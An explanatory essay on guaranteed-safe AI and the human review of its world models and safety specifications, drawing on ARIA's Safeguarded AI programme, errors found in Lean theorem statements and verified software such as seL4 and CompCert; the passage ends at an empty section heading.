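# Human review of safety specifications beyond mathematics in guaranteed-safe AI

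## What guaranteed-safe AI proposals ask people to review

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a mathematical proof that the system stays within agreed limits or a proven bound on the probability that it does not. The idea comes from formal verification, in which engineers write down in mathematical language what a program must do and then prove that the program does it. Such a proof covers every case, which testing cannot do. But it only shows that the system matches what was written down. Human reviewers still have to judge whether the text captures what people want and describes the world correctly.

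Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of proposals and gave it a common definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They begin their case for it with the weakness of testing. They note that ChatGPT went through several months of evaluation before its release, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. Test results also hold only for conditions like those of the test, and a powerful AI system is likely to change its surroundings.

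### Three components and a conditional guarantee

The framework has three components. A world model, W, describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification, S, describes which effects are acceptable, in W's terms. A verifier shows that the system meets S relative to W, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

A neural network could balance the power supply of a village with rooftop solar panels, a shared battery and 150 car chargers of 7 kilowatts each. A single cable with a limit of 1,000 kilowatts joins the village to the national grid. If all the cars charge at once, the chargers draw 1,050 kilowatts and overload the cable, so every minute the controller decides how hard to run the battery and which chargers to hold back. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025),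 the SAGEflex project is developing safety specifications for learning agents that could coordinate millions of such devices across Great Britain, and its lead, Thomas Morstyn, sees the lack of rigorous safeguards as the main gap holding back industry.

Formally, W is a function that takes the present state of the village and an action of the controller, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the meter readings. Where engineers have good statistics, as they might for cloud cover, one distribution is enough. Without such statistics, they can use nondeterminism, which means that W leaves the choice open without assigning probabilities, and the proof must hold for every possible outcome. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this treatment for human behaviour because they doubt that anyone can model people both readably and accurately. In the village, W might let each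 household plug in its car at any time.

S is also a function, which gives each pair of controller and world model a number between 0 and 1. In this example, the number could be the worst-case probability, across all the possibilities W leaves open, that the cable exceeds its limit at some point during a day. The verifier computes or bounds the number, and the controller passes if the result lies in a permitted range, say below one in 100,000. The guarantee is then that the controller satisfies S *relative to W*.

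Under the definition, the safety specification S should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model W should cover all future effects of the system that are relevant to S. Where feasible, it should overapproximate them, which means allowing at least everything the real system can do. The verifier does not check whether S and W meet these standards.

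### Why the proof itself needs little attention

Finding a proof about a neural network can require an enormous search, but checking one is comparatively easy. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a proof checker is a few hundred lines of human-written code. People need to understand that code, but they don't need to read the proof or the AI system. At the top level of the paper's ranking of verifiers, the proof is short enough for a person to follow, but the authors consider the level below sufficient for formal proofs.

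So nobody has to trust whatever found the proof. A language model may produce a million lines of proof by methods no one understands, and the checker will apply the same rules to each line. This matters because language models are getting good at finding proofs. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, relies on this point in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals. The call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications in three programming and proof languages. Given these specifications, off-the-shelf models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, the easiest language, and 27% in Lean, the hardest.

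The few hundred lines provide less assurance when the guarantee is weaker than a proof. The definition also allows estimates that approach the true probability of harm only as computing time grows. A certificate for such an estimate is the record of a randomised calculation. In *Safeguarded AI*, the first thesis of a programme he directed at ARIA, Dalrymple (2024) explains that checking the record means confirming that its random numbers match a public source and that each step is valid. If the method is correct only in the limit, the village cannot learn from a valid record how far the estimate was from the true probability when the computer stopped.

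### What stays in the trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not check. For the village, it consists of W, S, the checker, and the link between the controller in the proof and the controller that runs.

W may contain the assumption that a charger switches off when the controller tells it to. If a software update breaks this on some of the chargers, the proof remains valid but the cable overloads anyway. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula that limits the effect of such errors on the guarantee. If W is wrong with probability at most ε in each time step, a property proven over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-minute steps, a day has 1,440 steps. If ε is one in a million, a proof that the cable never overloads in W gives at least 99.86% confidence that it won't overload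 during a real day. If ε is one in 10,000, the figure drops to about 87%. The value of ε isn't part of the proof and has to come from measurement or from somebody's judgement of W.

The safety specification S can be inadequate even if the world model W is perfect. If S covers only the cable, a controller that holds back every charger all night may satisfy S even though the cars are uncharged in the morning.

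A bug in the checker could let it accept an invalid proof. This is the easiest of the worries to manage because the code is short, one checker can serve many applications, and Dalrymple wants the checker itself to be formally verified.

It is hard to show that a proof applies to the deployed system, because the proof concerns a mathematical function and the village runs a program on a chip. If an engineer compresses the neural network to fit a cheaper processor, the program computes a different function from the one that was verified. Dalrymple listed as a "stretch goal" a tool that would turn a verified network into an executable program with high assurance that the two match. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that replaced Dalrymple's in May 2026,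 Ammann points out that a regulator or customer who receives a proof from another organisation needs good reason to think it concerns the system in front of them.

Specialists in software and hardware can work on the checker and on the link to the chip, and they have an exact target, the function in the proof. Reviewers of W and S have no finished text to compare against. Their standard is the village itself and the wishes of the people who live there. (A mathematician who reads a theorem statement faces the question about wishes but has no village to worry about.)

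Good deployment practice can reduce reliance on W. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that compare incoming data with W while the system runs, and a backup controller that takes over if the data don't match W. They also suggest guarantees that expire after a fixed period unless the system passes verification again. If chargers stop obeying commands, the meters will soon show loads that W rules out, but no meter reading will show that S leaves out the drivers. The backup controller also needs its own specification and world model, with weaker assumptions, so people have more to review.

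One objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that the world is too complex for any world model W to be accurate enough. The authors answer that W can include uncertainty about itself, and that any strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world. A world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public can dispute them, as they do in other safety-critical industries. This is a good reply to the charge that guaranteed-safe AI assumes more than other approaches do, but it doesn't show that people who read an explicit assumption will notice if it is false.

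### The levels that depend on human audit

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining W and S by how much safety each would give "if successfully implemented". W and S are ranked on separate scales, so the same number on both does not imply the same degree of safety.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None |
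| 1 | A black-box simulator, trained on data | Human judges rate the system by intuition |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Causal models, fully audited by human domain experts | Hand-written formal text for limited properties |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly abstract the laws of physics | Logic at the top, with neural networks standing for some human concepts |
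| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written text composed of human-audited parts |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal text for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | | A complete encoding of everything people might want |

At level 3 for world models, review begins to involve domain experts, such as grid engineers, who know the system but may not read formal notation. The world model at this level is a causal model, which states which quantities influence which others and how strongly. Machine learning may help to write it. According to the paper, language models can already draft such models as programs, which belong at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far people audit them. The same file can therefore move up a level unchanged once engineers have gone through it.

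The definition of level 3 does not specify an audit procedure or an error rate that auditors must achieve. In the village, the auditors would want to know, for example, whether W allows all 150 chargers to start in the same minute, as they might when a cheap night tariff begins, and whether it allows one cloud to reduce solar output from every roof at once. An expert can find a wrong connection between such quantities by reading W, but has to think of a missing one unprompted.

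The proof from physics at level 4 does not fully replace the expert. The authors expect the computation to be immense, and they concede that even a perfect physical model falls short. The laws of physics alone do not settle whether a molecule is toxic, which depends on facts about human cells, or when people charge their cars. A single system may mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of its users. The scale is also looser than its numbering suggests. The authors put hand-built engineering models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5, although people wrote those models and have to vouch for them.

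At level 5 for specifications, an AI writes the formal text and people audit its parts, whereas at levels 3 and 6 people write the text themselves. This is attractive because the parts can be small, and a part that has passed an audit once can be used in many specifications.

The risk is that correct parts are combined incorrectly. Suppose grid engineers approve correct definitions of "overload" and "outage". The AI then writes a specification that bounds the probability of an overload *and* an outage on the same day, but the operator wanted a separate bound on each. A controller could satisfy this specification and still overload the cable every day, as long as there was no outage. Auditors might catch the mistake if they also reviewed the formula that combines the definitions, but then someone would have to understand the whole specification, and dividing it into small parts would save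 less effort.

Both rankings assume success, so they are not evidence that experts can do the audits. The authors argue that once a domain has satisfactory specifications, developers can verify new AI systems against the same specifications at a much lower marginal cost. This seems plausible for S, but world models go out of date faster. Dalrymple's open problems for the electricity grid include keeping network models up to date as new rooftop solar panels appear.

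### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to build all this is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. It has £59 million in funding, according to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple's thesis described a "gatekeeper", a workflow in which frontier AI helps people write W and S, searches for proofs, and trains a controller that passes verification. His candidates for an early demonstration included balancing electricity grids.

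Dalrymple wrote that the models "must be audited by teams of humans" because W is the root of trust for certification. The modelling language therefore has to be one that people can understand. AI assistants would develop the models with domain experts, who would supervise them. Dalrymple aimed to show that, with the right tool, experts without mathematical training could build and refine models of their own systems.

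Dalrymple's criteria for a first application made the audit easier than it might be in other fields. He wanted a field with a solid scientific consensus and no serious measurement problems, where the main difficulty is the number of interacting parts. Success there would be little evidence of success in fields where experts disagree. In a footnote on models of crime and social outcomes, he also warned that even a fully explainable model can encode bias "in hard-to-notice ways".

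In November 2025 the programme dropped its machine-learning track. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that frontier models had advanced faster than he expected, that many of the capabilities he had meant to fund now seemed likely to be developed anyway, and that he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the award. ARIA moved the track's £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. It later shifted the applications work towards cybersecurity and cancelled a planned call for cyber-physical projects, a category that includes grid controllers. Dalrymple became technical advisor and Nora Ammann took over as director.

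Ammann has given up on one of the original aims, early international agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers, which she now considers less likely. In her thesis, she writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to understand and audit carefully. This reasoning is sound but leaves out the growth in the amount of review: making proofs easier to find reduces every human task except reading W and S, and it also increases the number of systems for which someone will want a W and an S. Dalrymple stated the audit as a condition of the design. Ammann goes further and makes it a research goal, with funding for tools that would let a small team audit the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents.

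ARIA now lists eight funded cybersecurity projects and still names grid balancing as a domain where it might demonstrate the tools. On its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, it accepts further cybersecurity proposals on a rolling basis and asks for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". ARIA warns in its call for proposals that a specification may be incomplete and that assumptions may fail in deployment, and it provides for an independent team to attack each verified component. Earlier cyber-physical projects continue to their scheduled end, and Ammann leaves open whether another call for applications will follow in 2027.

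## The intent gap, and how it looks in a mathematical theorem statement

The intent gap is the difference between what people want and what the formal text, read literally, requires of the real world. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the phrase in software for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. Its example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, some people would want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of the 2, while others would want 1, 3, 4, which drops the 2 altogether. A language model will write tidy code for one of these readings, which may not be the one the user meant.

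### Choice, translation and modelling

The duplicates request goes wrong before anyone writes code, because the user has not settled what counts as success. This part of the gap is choice, the step from what people want to a stated requirement. In the village with the car chargers, residents want reliable electricity and charged cars. The network operator may turn those wishes into a requirement that the cable never carries more than 1,000 kilowatts, which does not require that the cars get charged.

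Translation is the step from the stated requirement to formal text. An engineer who limits the average load over each hour, when the operator meant the load at every moment, has mistranslated the requirement. Modelling is the step from the formal text to the world. The formula contains a symbol for the load on the cable, and the proof is worth little if the meter that supplies its value is on the wrong side of the battery.

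Each part needs a different reviewer. A resident can object to the choice without seeing a formula. Someone has to read the formula and know what the operator asked for to catch the hourly average. Only a person who knows the wiring will spot the misplaced meter.

### Requirements, assumptions and the machine

Software engineers have had a scheme for keeping these things apart since the 1990s. It separates the machine, which developers build, from the environment, the part of the world where people will judge the machine's effects. Jackson (1997) sets it out briefly in *The meaning of requirements*, and he developed it with Pamela Zave in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", published the same year.

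A requirement, R, is a condition on the environment that people wish to bring about. An environment assertion, E, is a condition on the environment that they believe holds whatever the machine does. It is often called a domain assumption. A machine specification, S, covers only the events and states that the machine shares with the environment, such as a button press or the setting of a switch. The developers then have to show that

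E, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows from E and S by logic, with no further knowledge of the environment.

In Jackson's notation, the safety specification of guaranteed-safe AI corresponds to R, not S, because it describes acceptable effects on the surroundings. The world model corresponds to E, and the controller takes the place of S.

Jackson gives the example of a lift. The requirement is that the car stops level with the floor, but the computer can't observe the car's position. It can only switch a motor and read a sensor at each floor. Two of the environment assertions are that the sensor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and that a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The machine specification can then simply be to switch off the motor when the sensor comes on, and the car halts 0.25 inches below the floor. If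 the brakes wear and the car travels another 12 inches instead, it halts 3.75 inches above the floor and passengers trip. The computer has still done everything S requires, and R still follows from E and S, but E is no longer true.

In this scheme, the proof covers only the deduction. Choice is how people arrive at R, and translation is writing R, E and S as formal text. Modelling concerns whether E is true and whether the words in E and R refer to anything definite in the world.

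Jackson regards linking words to the world as a serious difficulty. In an airline's system, "flight" looks like a basic term, but people disagree about whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two legs on two aircraft make one flight or two. He advises relying on a few terms that people can recognise reliably and defining the rest from them, as "uncle" and "second cousin" can be defined from male, female and parent. In the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary based on "Four dark corners", a designation explains informally what a basic term refers to in the environment, while a definition builds a new term formally from others. In the village, "overload" is defined as a load above 1,000 kilowatts, which a reviewer can check on the page. "Load" needs a designation that says where on the cable it is measured and how often, and a reviewer has to check that against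 the cable itself.

Some requirements are clear and easy to formalise, but no machine can meet them. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to forget a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. An ordinary lift cannot detect which passenger pressed which button. "Charge first the cars that people need first" may have the same problem in the village, since meters don't record when anyone plans to leave. E must also describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, and Jackson warns that changes in human habits are notoriously hard to predict.

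### Sound, complete and vacuous specifications

A specification can be too strict or too lax, and people need separate words for the two. It is sound if it rejects no behaviour people would accept. It is complete if it rejects every behaviour people would not accept. A specification is vacuous if a system can satisfy it for a trivial reason, such as impossible assumptions or because the system does nothing. Take a program that should return the items that two lists have in common, once each and in any order:

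- Sound: "Every item in the output occurs in both lists." No correct program fails this, although many wrong ones pass.
- Complete: "The output contains exactly the shared items, once each, in ascending order." No wrong program passes, although some correct ones fail because of the order.
- Vacuous: "If either list has fewer than zero items, the output is correct." Every program passes, since no such list exists.

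Lahiri reports a real case of this task in which GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring that every item in the output occurs in both lists and that the output has no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it, because it doesn't require shared items to appear in the output. An automated test that alters correct outputs and checks whether the specification still accepts them exposed the fault, and changing one "if" to "if and only if" fixed it.

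The terms "incomplete" and "unsound" also apply to theorem statements if we treat a statement as a test that proofs pass or fail. A statement weaker than the intended theorem is incomplete, because it can be passed by proofs that mathematicians would not count as proofs of that theorem. A statement made false by a mistake is unsound, because every proof fails, including a correct proof of the intended theorem.

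### What a reviewer of a Lean statement checks

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. A theorem statement in Lean lists variables and hypotheses, then gives a conclusion. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress that Lean's proof checker, called the kernel, does not certify that the formal statement matches the theorem in the textbook.

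To judge that match, a reviewer must read the whole statement and understand every definition behind it. A familiar name may mean something slightly different in Lean than in the source. The order of quantifiers matters too. "Every charger is off at some moment" is a much weaker claim than "at some moment every charger is off", but in formal notation the two differ only in which quantifier comes first. Hypotheses can be missing, superfluous or attached to the wrong variable. In the Lean version of one problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, someone wrote m ≠ 0 where the problem needed n ≠ 0.

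Edge cases are tedious to check because authors tend to leave them to the reader's good sense. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so a Lean statement about every natural number n includes n = 0 even if the textbook meant positive whole numbers. Published theorems can also overlook edge cases. A 2021 paper in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, gives an upper bound on a probability, and the bound contains the logarithm of a whole number ℓ. If ℓ = 1, the logarithm is zero and the inequality cannot hold, because the probability is greater than zero. The theorem needed the assumption that ℓ is at least 2, which the paper did not state. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, list this among the slips they found when writing the theorem in Lean.

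### Two faults worked through

Subtraction shows how a statement can look right and be false. In Lean, the difference of two natural numbers must be a natural number, so subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 3 equals 0. The statement that a − b + b = a for all natural numbers a and b is therefore false and cannot be proved. For a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is 0 + 3 = 3, but the right side is 2. Using integers or adding the hypothesis that b is at most a fixes the statement.

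The same convention can make a statement far too easy to prove. Suppose an engineer specifies that the spare capacity of the village cable, 1,000 minus the load, is never negative, and declares the load as a natural number. When all 150 cars charge at once, the load is 1,050, and under the convention the spare capacity is 1,000 − 1,050 = 0, which is not negative. Every controller therefore satisfies the specification, including one that overloads the cable every night.

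Lean also returns zero for division by zero and for the square root of −1. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over about 10,000 statements in 13 versions of five benchmarks, which are problem sets for testing automatic provers. The checkers flagged 796 subtractions and 1,518 divisions because they could not confirm that the conventions were harmless.

A theorem with contradictory hypotheses is valid whatever its conclusion. "If n is less than 5 and greater than 7, then n = 1,000" is a valid theorem because no n meets the conditions, and the conclusion could just as well be n = 2,000. In practice the contradiction is harder to see. One statement in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, was about a repeating pattern whose shortest period was meant to be N. The author wrote this as the condition that no number smaller than N is a period. Ammanamanchi and colleagues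 found that nothing could satisfy the hypotheses, most likely because zero is smaller than N and shifting a pattern by zero always leaves it unchanged. A prover could therefore derive the conclusion without doing any combinatorics. Reviewers can guard against this by looking for one concrete object that satisfies all the hypotheses.

### Why the gap is mostly translation in mathematics

All these slips are errors of translation. Mathematics has no modelling part, because the intended object is itself mathematical. A Lean statement about prime numbers doesn't have to model anything physical. Usually somebody has also made the choice already, by publishing the theorem. Lahiri similarly distinguishes autoformalization, in which an AI system translates a complete text into formal logic and should be faithful to all of it, from formalising a user's request, which is incomplete from the start.

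Mathematicians also share their definitions. Most Lean statements build on Mathlib, a library whose community reviews its definitions. If Mathlib's definition of a continuous function were wrong, people would soon fail to prove textbook facts about continuous functions and look for the reason. A reviewer who sees the definition in a new theorem can rely on that earlier use.

People can share whole statements too. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau et al., 2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open problems. When OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the Lean version used the statement from this collection with only technical changes, so readers could compare the claim with a statement other people had already written.

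The third advantage is that mathematicians already know many consequences of a correct definition and can prove them as tests. The collection contains 2,144 such test statements, and contributors have proved about 98% of them. For example, Hadamard matrices are square arrays of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to one another. The conjecture that they exist in every size 4k is open, but mathematicians have proved every case up to k = 166, so a formaliser can state those cases next to the conjecture. If a prover disproves one of them, the definition is wrong. Engineers can test a specification of the village grid similarly, but they have to supply the expected answers themselves, and most of those answers are judgements or measurements.

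The errors fixed in the collection support the claim about translation. Firsching and colleagues classify at least 83% of 291 fixed errors as translation errors, as distinct from cases where the source lacked detail or did not state what its author intended. The share among all errors may be lower, because these are only the errors somebody noticed. Firsching and colleagues also observe that a Lean expert who doesn't know the mathematical field finds translation errors the easiest to fix.

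### How often formal statements are wrong

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that pair each problem in ordinary language with a Lean statement. One of them, miniF2F, has 488 problems from competitions and textbooks. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the two versions of every problem by hand. They found mismatches in more than half of the problems and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems had no valid proof as written. Far more were too easy, so researchers had been crediting provers with harder theorems than the provers had proved. They classed 81 problems as "excessively simplified". Among the 36 of these in the validation half of the benchmark, the strongest prover they tested solved 31 before the corrections and 19 afterwards.

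*ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower error rate for the same benchmark. Its experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of miniF2F's human-written statements, and in 38.5% of those in ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems. Part of the difference is that Ospanov and colleagues were stricter. They also corrected faults in the ordinary-language versions, and they counted it as a mismatch when the Lean text gave away an answer that competitors were supposed to find. *FormalRx* (2026), which proposes its own classification of such errors, adds that experts often disagree about what counts as a mismatch and that *ReForm*'s labels follow inconsistent criteria. Any error rate for miniF2F therefore depends on how much deviation the reviewers accepted.

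Machine-checked faults avoid that problem, though they cover only a narrow class of errors. The checkers of Ammanamanchi and colleagues produced 4,833 warnings. A program could certify that something was wrong in 398 of these cases, such as a statement with a counterexample or impossible hypotheses. The count includes several copies of the same benchmarks. More than half of the certified faults, 208, come from one benchmark of 325 problems, where the checkers found 199 uses of unproven axioms. The total is therefore a poor guide to how often people mistranslate a theorem.

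Research mathematics is a better test of expert review. Browning and colleagues, most of them mathematicians at Imperial College London, spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 *Annals* papers in Lean by hand. The team had Lean experience and expertise across a range of fields, and reviewed each statement in depth. They then ran three rounds of AI audit and checked the findings themselves. For 32 papers, the audits found nothing of mathematical significance. For 7, they found an assumption missing from the published paper, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. For the other 11, or 22%, they found mistakes in the formalisation that the expert review had missed.

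That figure is the most informative one here, because these reviewers were about as well qualified as reviewers get. The statements were also mostly easy to formalise, since 36 of the 50 were at the lowest of five difficulty levels, where Mathlib already has every definition needed. However, the paper does not report how serious the 11 mistakes were. Nobody has found another error since the release of the corrected set, even though provers had produced accepted proofs for 40 of the theorems by early October 2026.

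The kind of error matters as well as its frequency. Firsching and colleagues audited 100 statements from their own collection, all of which had passed human review, and found at least 14 unfaithful. Seven were still valid problems of at least the original difficulty, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. An unprovable statement wastes effort, but it can't give anyone false confidence, and disproving it exposes the mistake. A statement that is too weak gets a valid proof. In a safety specification, this would be the dangerous kind of error, because the verifier would approve a system it should reject.

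AI systems now write many formal statements themselves. Ospanov and colleagues looked at Herald, a system that translates mathematics into Lean. An AI judge had approved about 97% of its translations of miniF2F, but Lean experts accepted about 66%. The experts accepted around 89% of translations by a second system, Kimina, but its score fell to about 76% when the problems were given in their original competition wording. Newer systems may not have solved this problem. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a majority of human reviewers judged 47 of 59 AI-written statements (80%) faithful.

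Later, a check in Lean showed that one of the statements these reviewers had approved was unfaithful to its source. It concerned an infinite series and used a Lean definition of "sum" that requires a series of real numbers to converge even after every minus sign becomes a plus. The source had no such condition, but the reviewers saw only a standard definition with an ordinary name. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges but fails the stricter test, so the Lean theorem would not cover it.

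The samples of research-level statements are tiny. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), the first author checked seven AI formalisations of statements from research papers and found four faithful. Of the other three, one lacked its central definition and another captured only one direction of an equivalence. All four faithful ones came from the papers the author had used to choose the AI model, so four out of seven may overstate how often the model is faithful.

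### Where mathematics has a choice gap too

The contrast with the village is only partial, because mathematics papers also rely on conventions that experts share but do not write down. Browning and colleagues were surprised by how often this happened. A "solution" of a differential equation can be a classical solution or any of several weaker kinds, and the Fourier transform can produce an ordinary function or a more general object called a distribution. The papers didn't always make clear which meaning was intended. Care with Lean could not resolve these ambiguities, so the team wrote to the papers' authors, and it thanks twelve of them in its acknowledgements for answering questions.

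Formalizing a problem sometimes changes the question. One Erdős problem was whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by any prime raised to a certain power. According to Firsching and colleagues, repeated attempts to write this in Lean showed that the question needed several extra hypotheses, for example that no prime power divides every value of the polynomial. The informal version of the problem now includes them. Whoever added them was deciding what the problem should be, which is a choice in the same sense as the network operator's decision about the cable.

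Unlike the operator, mathematicians can prove that two formulations are equivalent, if they are, and then it doesn't matter which one they choose. ProofNet's first version defined "perfect set" itself because Mathlib had no definition, and a later version uses the one Mathlib has since added. The two definitions are equivalent on paper, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to swap them in Lean must first prove it.

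A shared library helps less when a theorem statement needs new definitions. Browning and colleagues sorted 207 *Annals* papers by how hard it would be to state their main theorems in Lean. They managed to state the main theorems of only 3 of the 56 papers at the middle level of difficulty and none of the 74 above it. Much of symplectic geometry and Lie theory is currently close to impossible to state because Mathlib lacks the basic concepts. Whoever adds those concepts will have to choose how to define them, and the first reviewers will have no record of earlier use to rely on. The error rates above come mostly from areas of mathematics where the necessary definitions already exist.

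Experts can read the same formal statement and disagree about whether it captures the intended problem. In 2025 an AI prover called Aristotle proved the Lean version of Erdős Problem 124. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the result as a trivial proof of a weaker problem than Erdős intended. Firsching and colleagues, whose collection supplied the statement, acknowledge that it included an unintended extra hypothesis but count the problem as proved, because Aristotle's proof did not use that hypothesis. Both groups accept the proof as valid but disagree about what Erdős, who died in 1996 and can no longer be asked, meant by the problem.

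## Reviewing specifications of software and networks

Unlike a theorem, a program runs on a physical chip alongside other programs, and somebody may be trying to break it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) defines "vericoding" as the use of AI to write formally verified code, and bases its optimism on a close analogy with automated theorem proving. The analogy works for finding proofs but covers only part of the review. As in mathematics, a reviewer must judge what the specification requires, which for software is the program's functional behaviour (which outputs it should give for which inputs). The reviewer must also judge the assumptions about the hardware, the compiler and the surrounding software, and the attacker model, which describes what an attacker can see, send and change.

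The formula for the village's cable allowed the world model to be wrong with a small probability ε in each minute, but an attacker can make a rare error frequent. If a program mishandles one message in a trillion, that message may never arrive by chance, but an attacker who finds it can send it every minute. Engineers can account for this with a nondeterministic world model, in which any message can arrive at any time.

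Listing everything else an attacker might do is harder. Suppose a program compares a password with the correct one letter by letter and stops at the first mistake. An attacker who times the replies can work out the password one letter at a time, even though every reply is correct. Philipp (2026) points out in *The Prover Is the Judge* that no proof of functional behaviour detects such leaks, so he tested for them with measuring tools. A presentation from Lean (2026) gives another example, an attack that broke differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to statistics to protect the people in the data. The attack exploited floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that computers use in place of exact ones, so a proof about exact numbers would not have covered it.

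### A verified firewall, one requirement at a time

When Dalrymple explained his programme's change of course to ARIA, his leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between two fixed points. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for such connections and now use the internet. The village's controller might receive commands from the operator's control room over such a connection. A firewall in front of the controller examines each packet, the unit in which data crosses the internet, and forwards or drops it according to a table of rules.

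A natural first specification is that, for every packet p, if the firewall forwards p, then the table contains a rule that allows p. A firewall that drops every packet satisfies this vacuously, because it never forwards anything. Anyone who can read the specification could notice this by asking which program would satisfy it while doing the least, and they would not need to know anything about electricity.

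**Availability.** The obvious fix is to also require that every packet matching an allowed rule gets through within 50 milliseconds. No real firewall can guarantee this, because an attacker can send packets faster than a processor can examine them. The engineers therefore have to add an assumption, such as that at most 20,000 packets arrive per second. The original requirement held whatever an attacker sent, but the availability requirement holds only if traffic stays within that limit. A grid engineer can judge the 50 milliseconds, because it depends on how late a battery command may arrive. Judging the 20,000 takes a network security specialist who knows how much traffic attackers can send.

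The phrase "gets through" also allows the firewall to forward a packet twice. A duplicate is harmless if the packet is a request for a meter reading, but not if it is a command to the battery to increase its discharge by 50 kilowatts. Only someone who knows the controller's commands can decide whether the specification should forbid duplicates.

The proof takes the firewall's rule table as given, so it would hold even for a table that allows everything. The operator's staff are the right people to check the table, since they know which machines need to reach the controller, and they can do so without formal notation. But they also need to know how the specification uses the table. Suppose one rule allows all commands from the control room and another blocks software updates from any sender. An update from the control room matches a rule that allows it, so the specification permits the firewall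 to forward it, although whoever wrote the table meant to block it. Many firewalls resolve such conflicts by applying the first rule that matches. To reflect this, the specification would have to require that the *first* matching rule allows the packet, and the staff would have to put the rule blocking updates before the one allowing commands.

The words "from the control room" need a designation in Jackson's sense, an explanation of what they refer to in the world. They could refer to the sender's address in the packet, which an attacker can forge, or to a cryptographic signature, which an attacker would need the control room's secret key to forge. A security specialist should make this choice. If the specialist chooses the signature, the proof will assume that the key stays secret.

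**Agreement with the receiver.** A packet might contain its command field twice, first "report the load" and then "switch on every charger". If the firewall reads only the first field and the controller obeys only the last, a forbidden command gets through even though the firewall meets every requirement so far. The specification also needs to require that the firewall and the controller read the same command in every forwarded packet. The controller's manufacturer could judge whether they do, as could a tester who can send the controller malformed packets. The firewall's developers may have no access to the controller's code, and an update to that code could make their description of the controller false. They can make the review easier by having the firewall replace each packet with a new one in a strict standard form. Reviewers then only have to find out how the controller reads that form.

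*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a real fault of this kind in Verdi, a verified system that keeps copies of data consistent across several servers. Verdi's messages used line breaks to separate commands, but the code that wrote them did not distinguish these separators from line breaks inside the data. A client could therefore make the server run a second command by putting a line break in an item's name.

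### What the seL4 and CompCert theorems cover

The best-known verified systems come with similar conditions. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its main theorem, from 2009, is that an abstract specification of the kernel allows everything its C code can do. The proof depended on the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of assembly code being correct. Later work removed the compiler from these assumptions for some processors, and also proved that the abstract specification enforces isolation between programs, except for leaks through timing. The isolation result helps reviewers because "no program can change another's memory without permission" is much easier to judge than a specification thousands of lines long.

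CompCert is a compiler that turns programs written in C into machine instructions. Its theorem is that if compilation succeeds, the compiled program does only what the source program could do. The exception is undefined behaviour, which covers operations that the C standard doesn't define, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem relies on CompCert's formal descriptions of C and of the processor.

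The US defence research agency DARPA tested verified software against attackers in its HACMS programme. According to Ammann, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple, speaking under his nickname Davidad, said HACMS had shown that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs "in the software domain". That phrase excludes attacks through hardware. Surviving attack is good evidence that a specification covers what the attackers tried, but they tried only what the test allowed. Ammann adds that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

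### Where people found faults in verified systems

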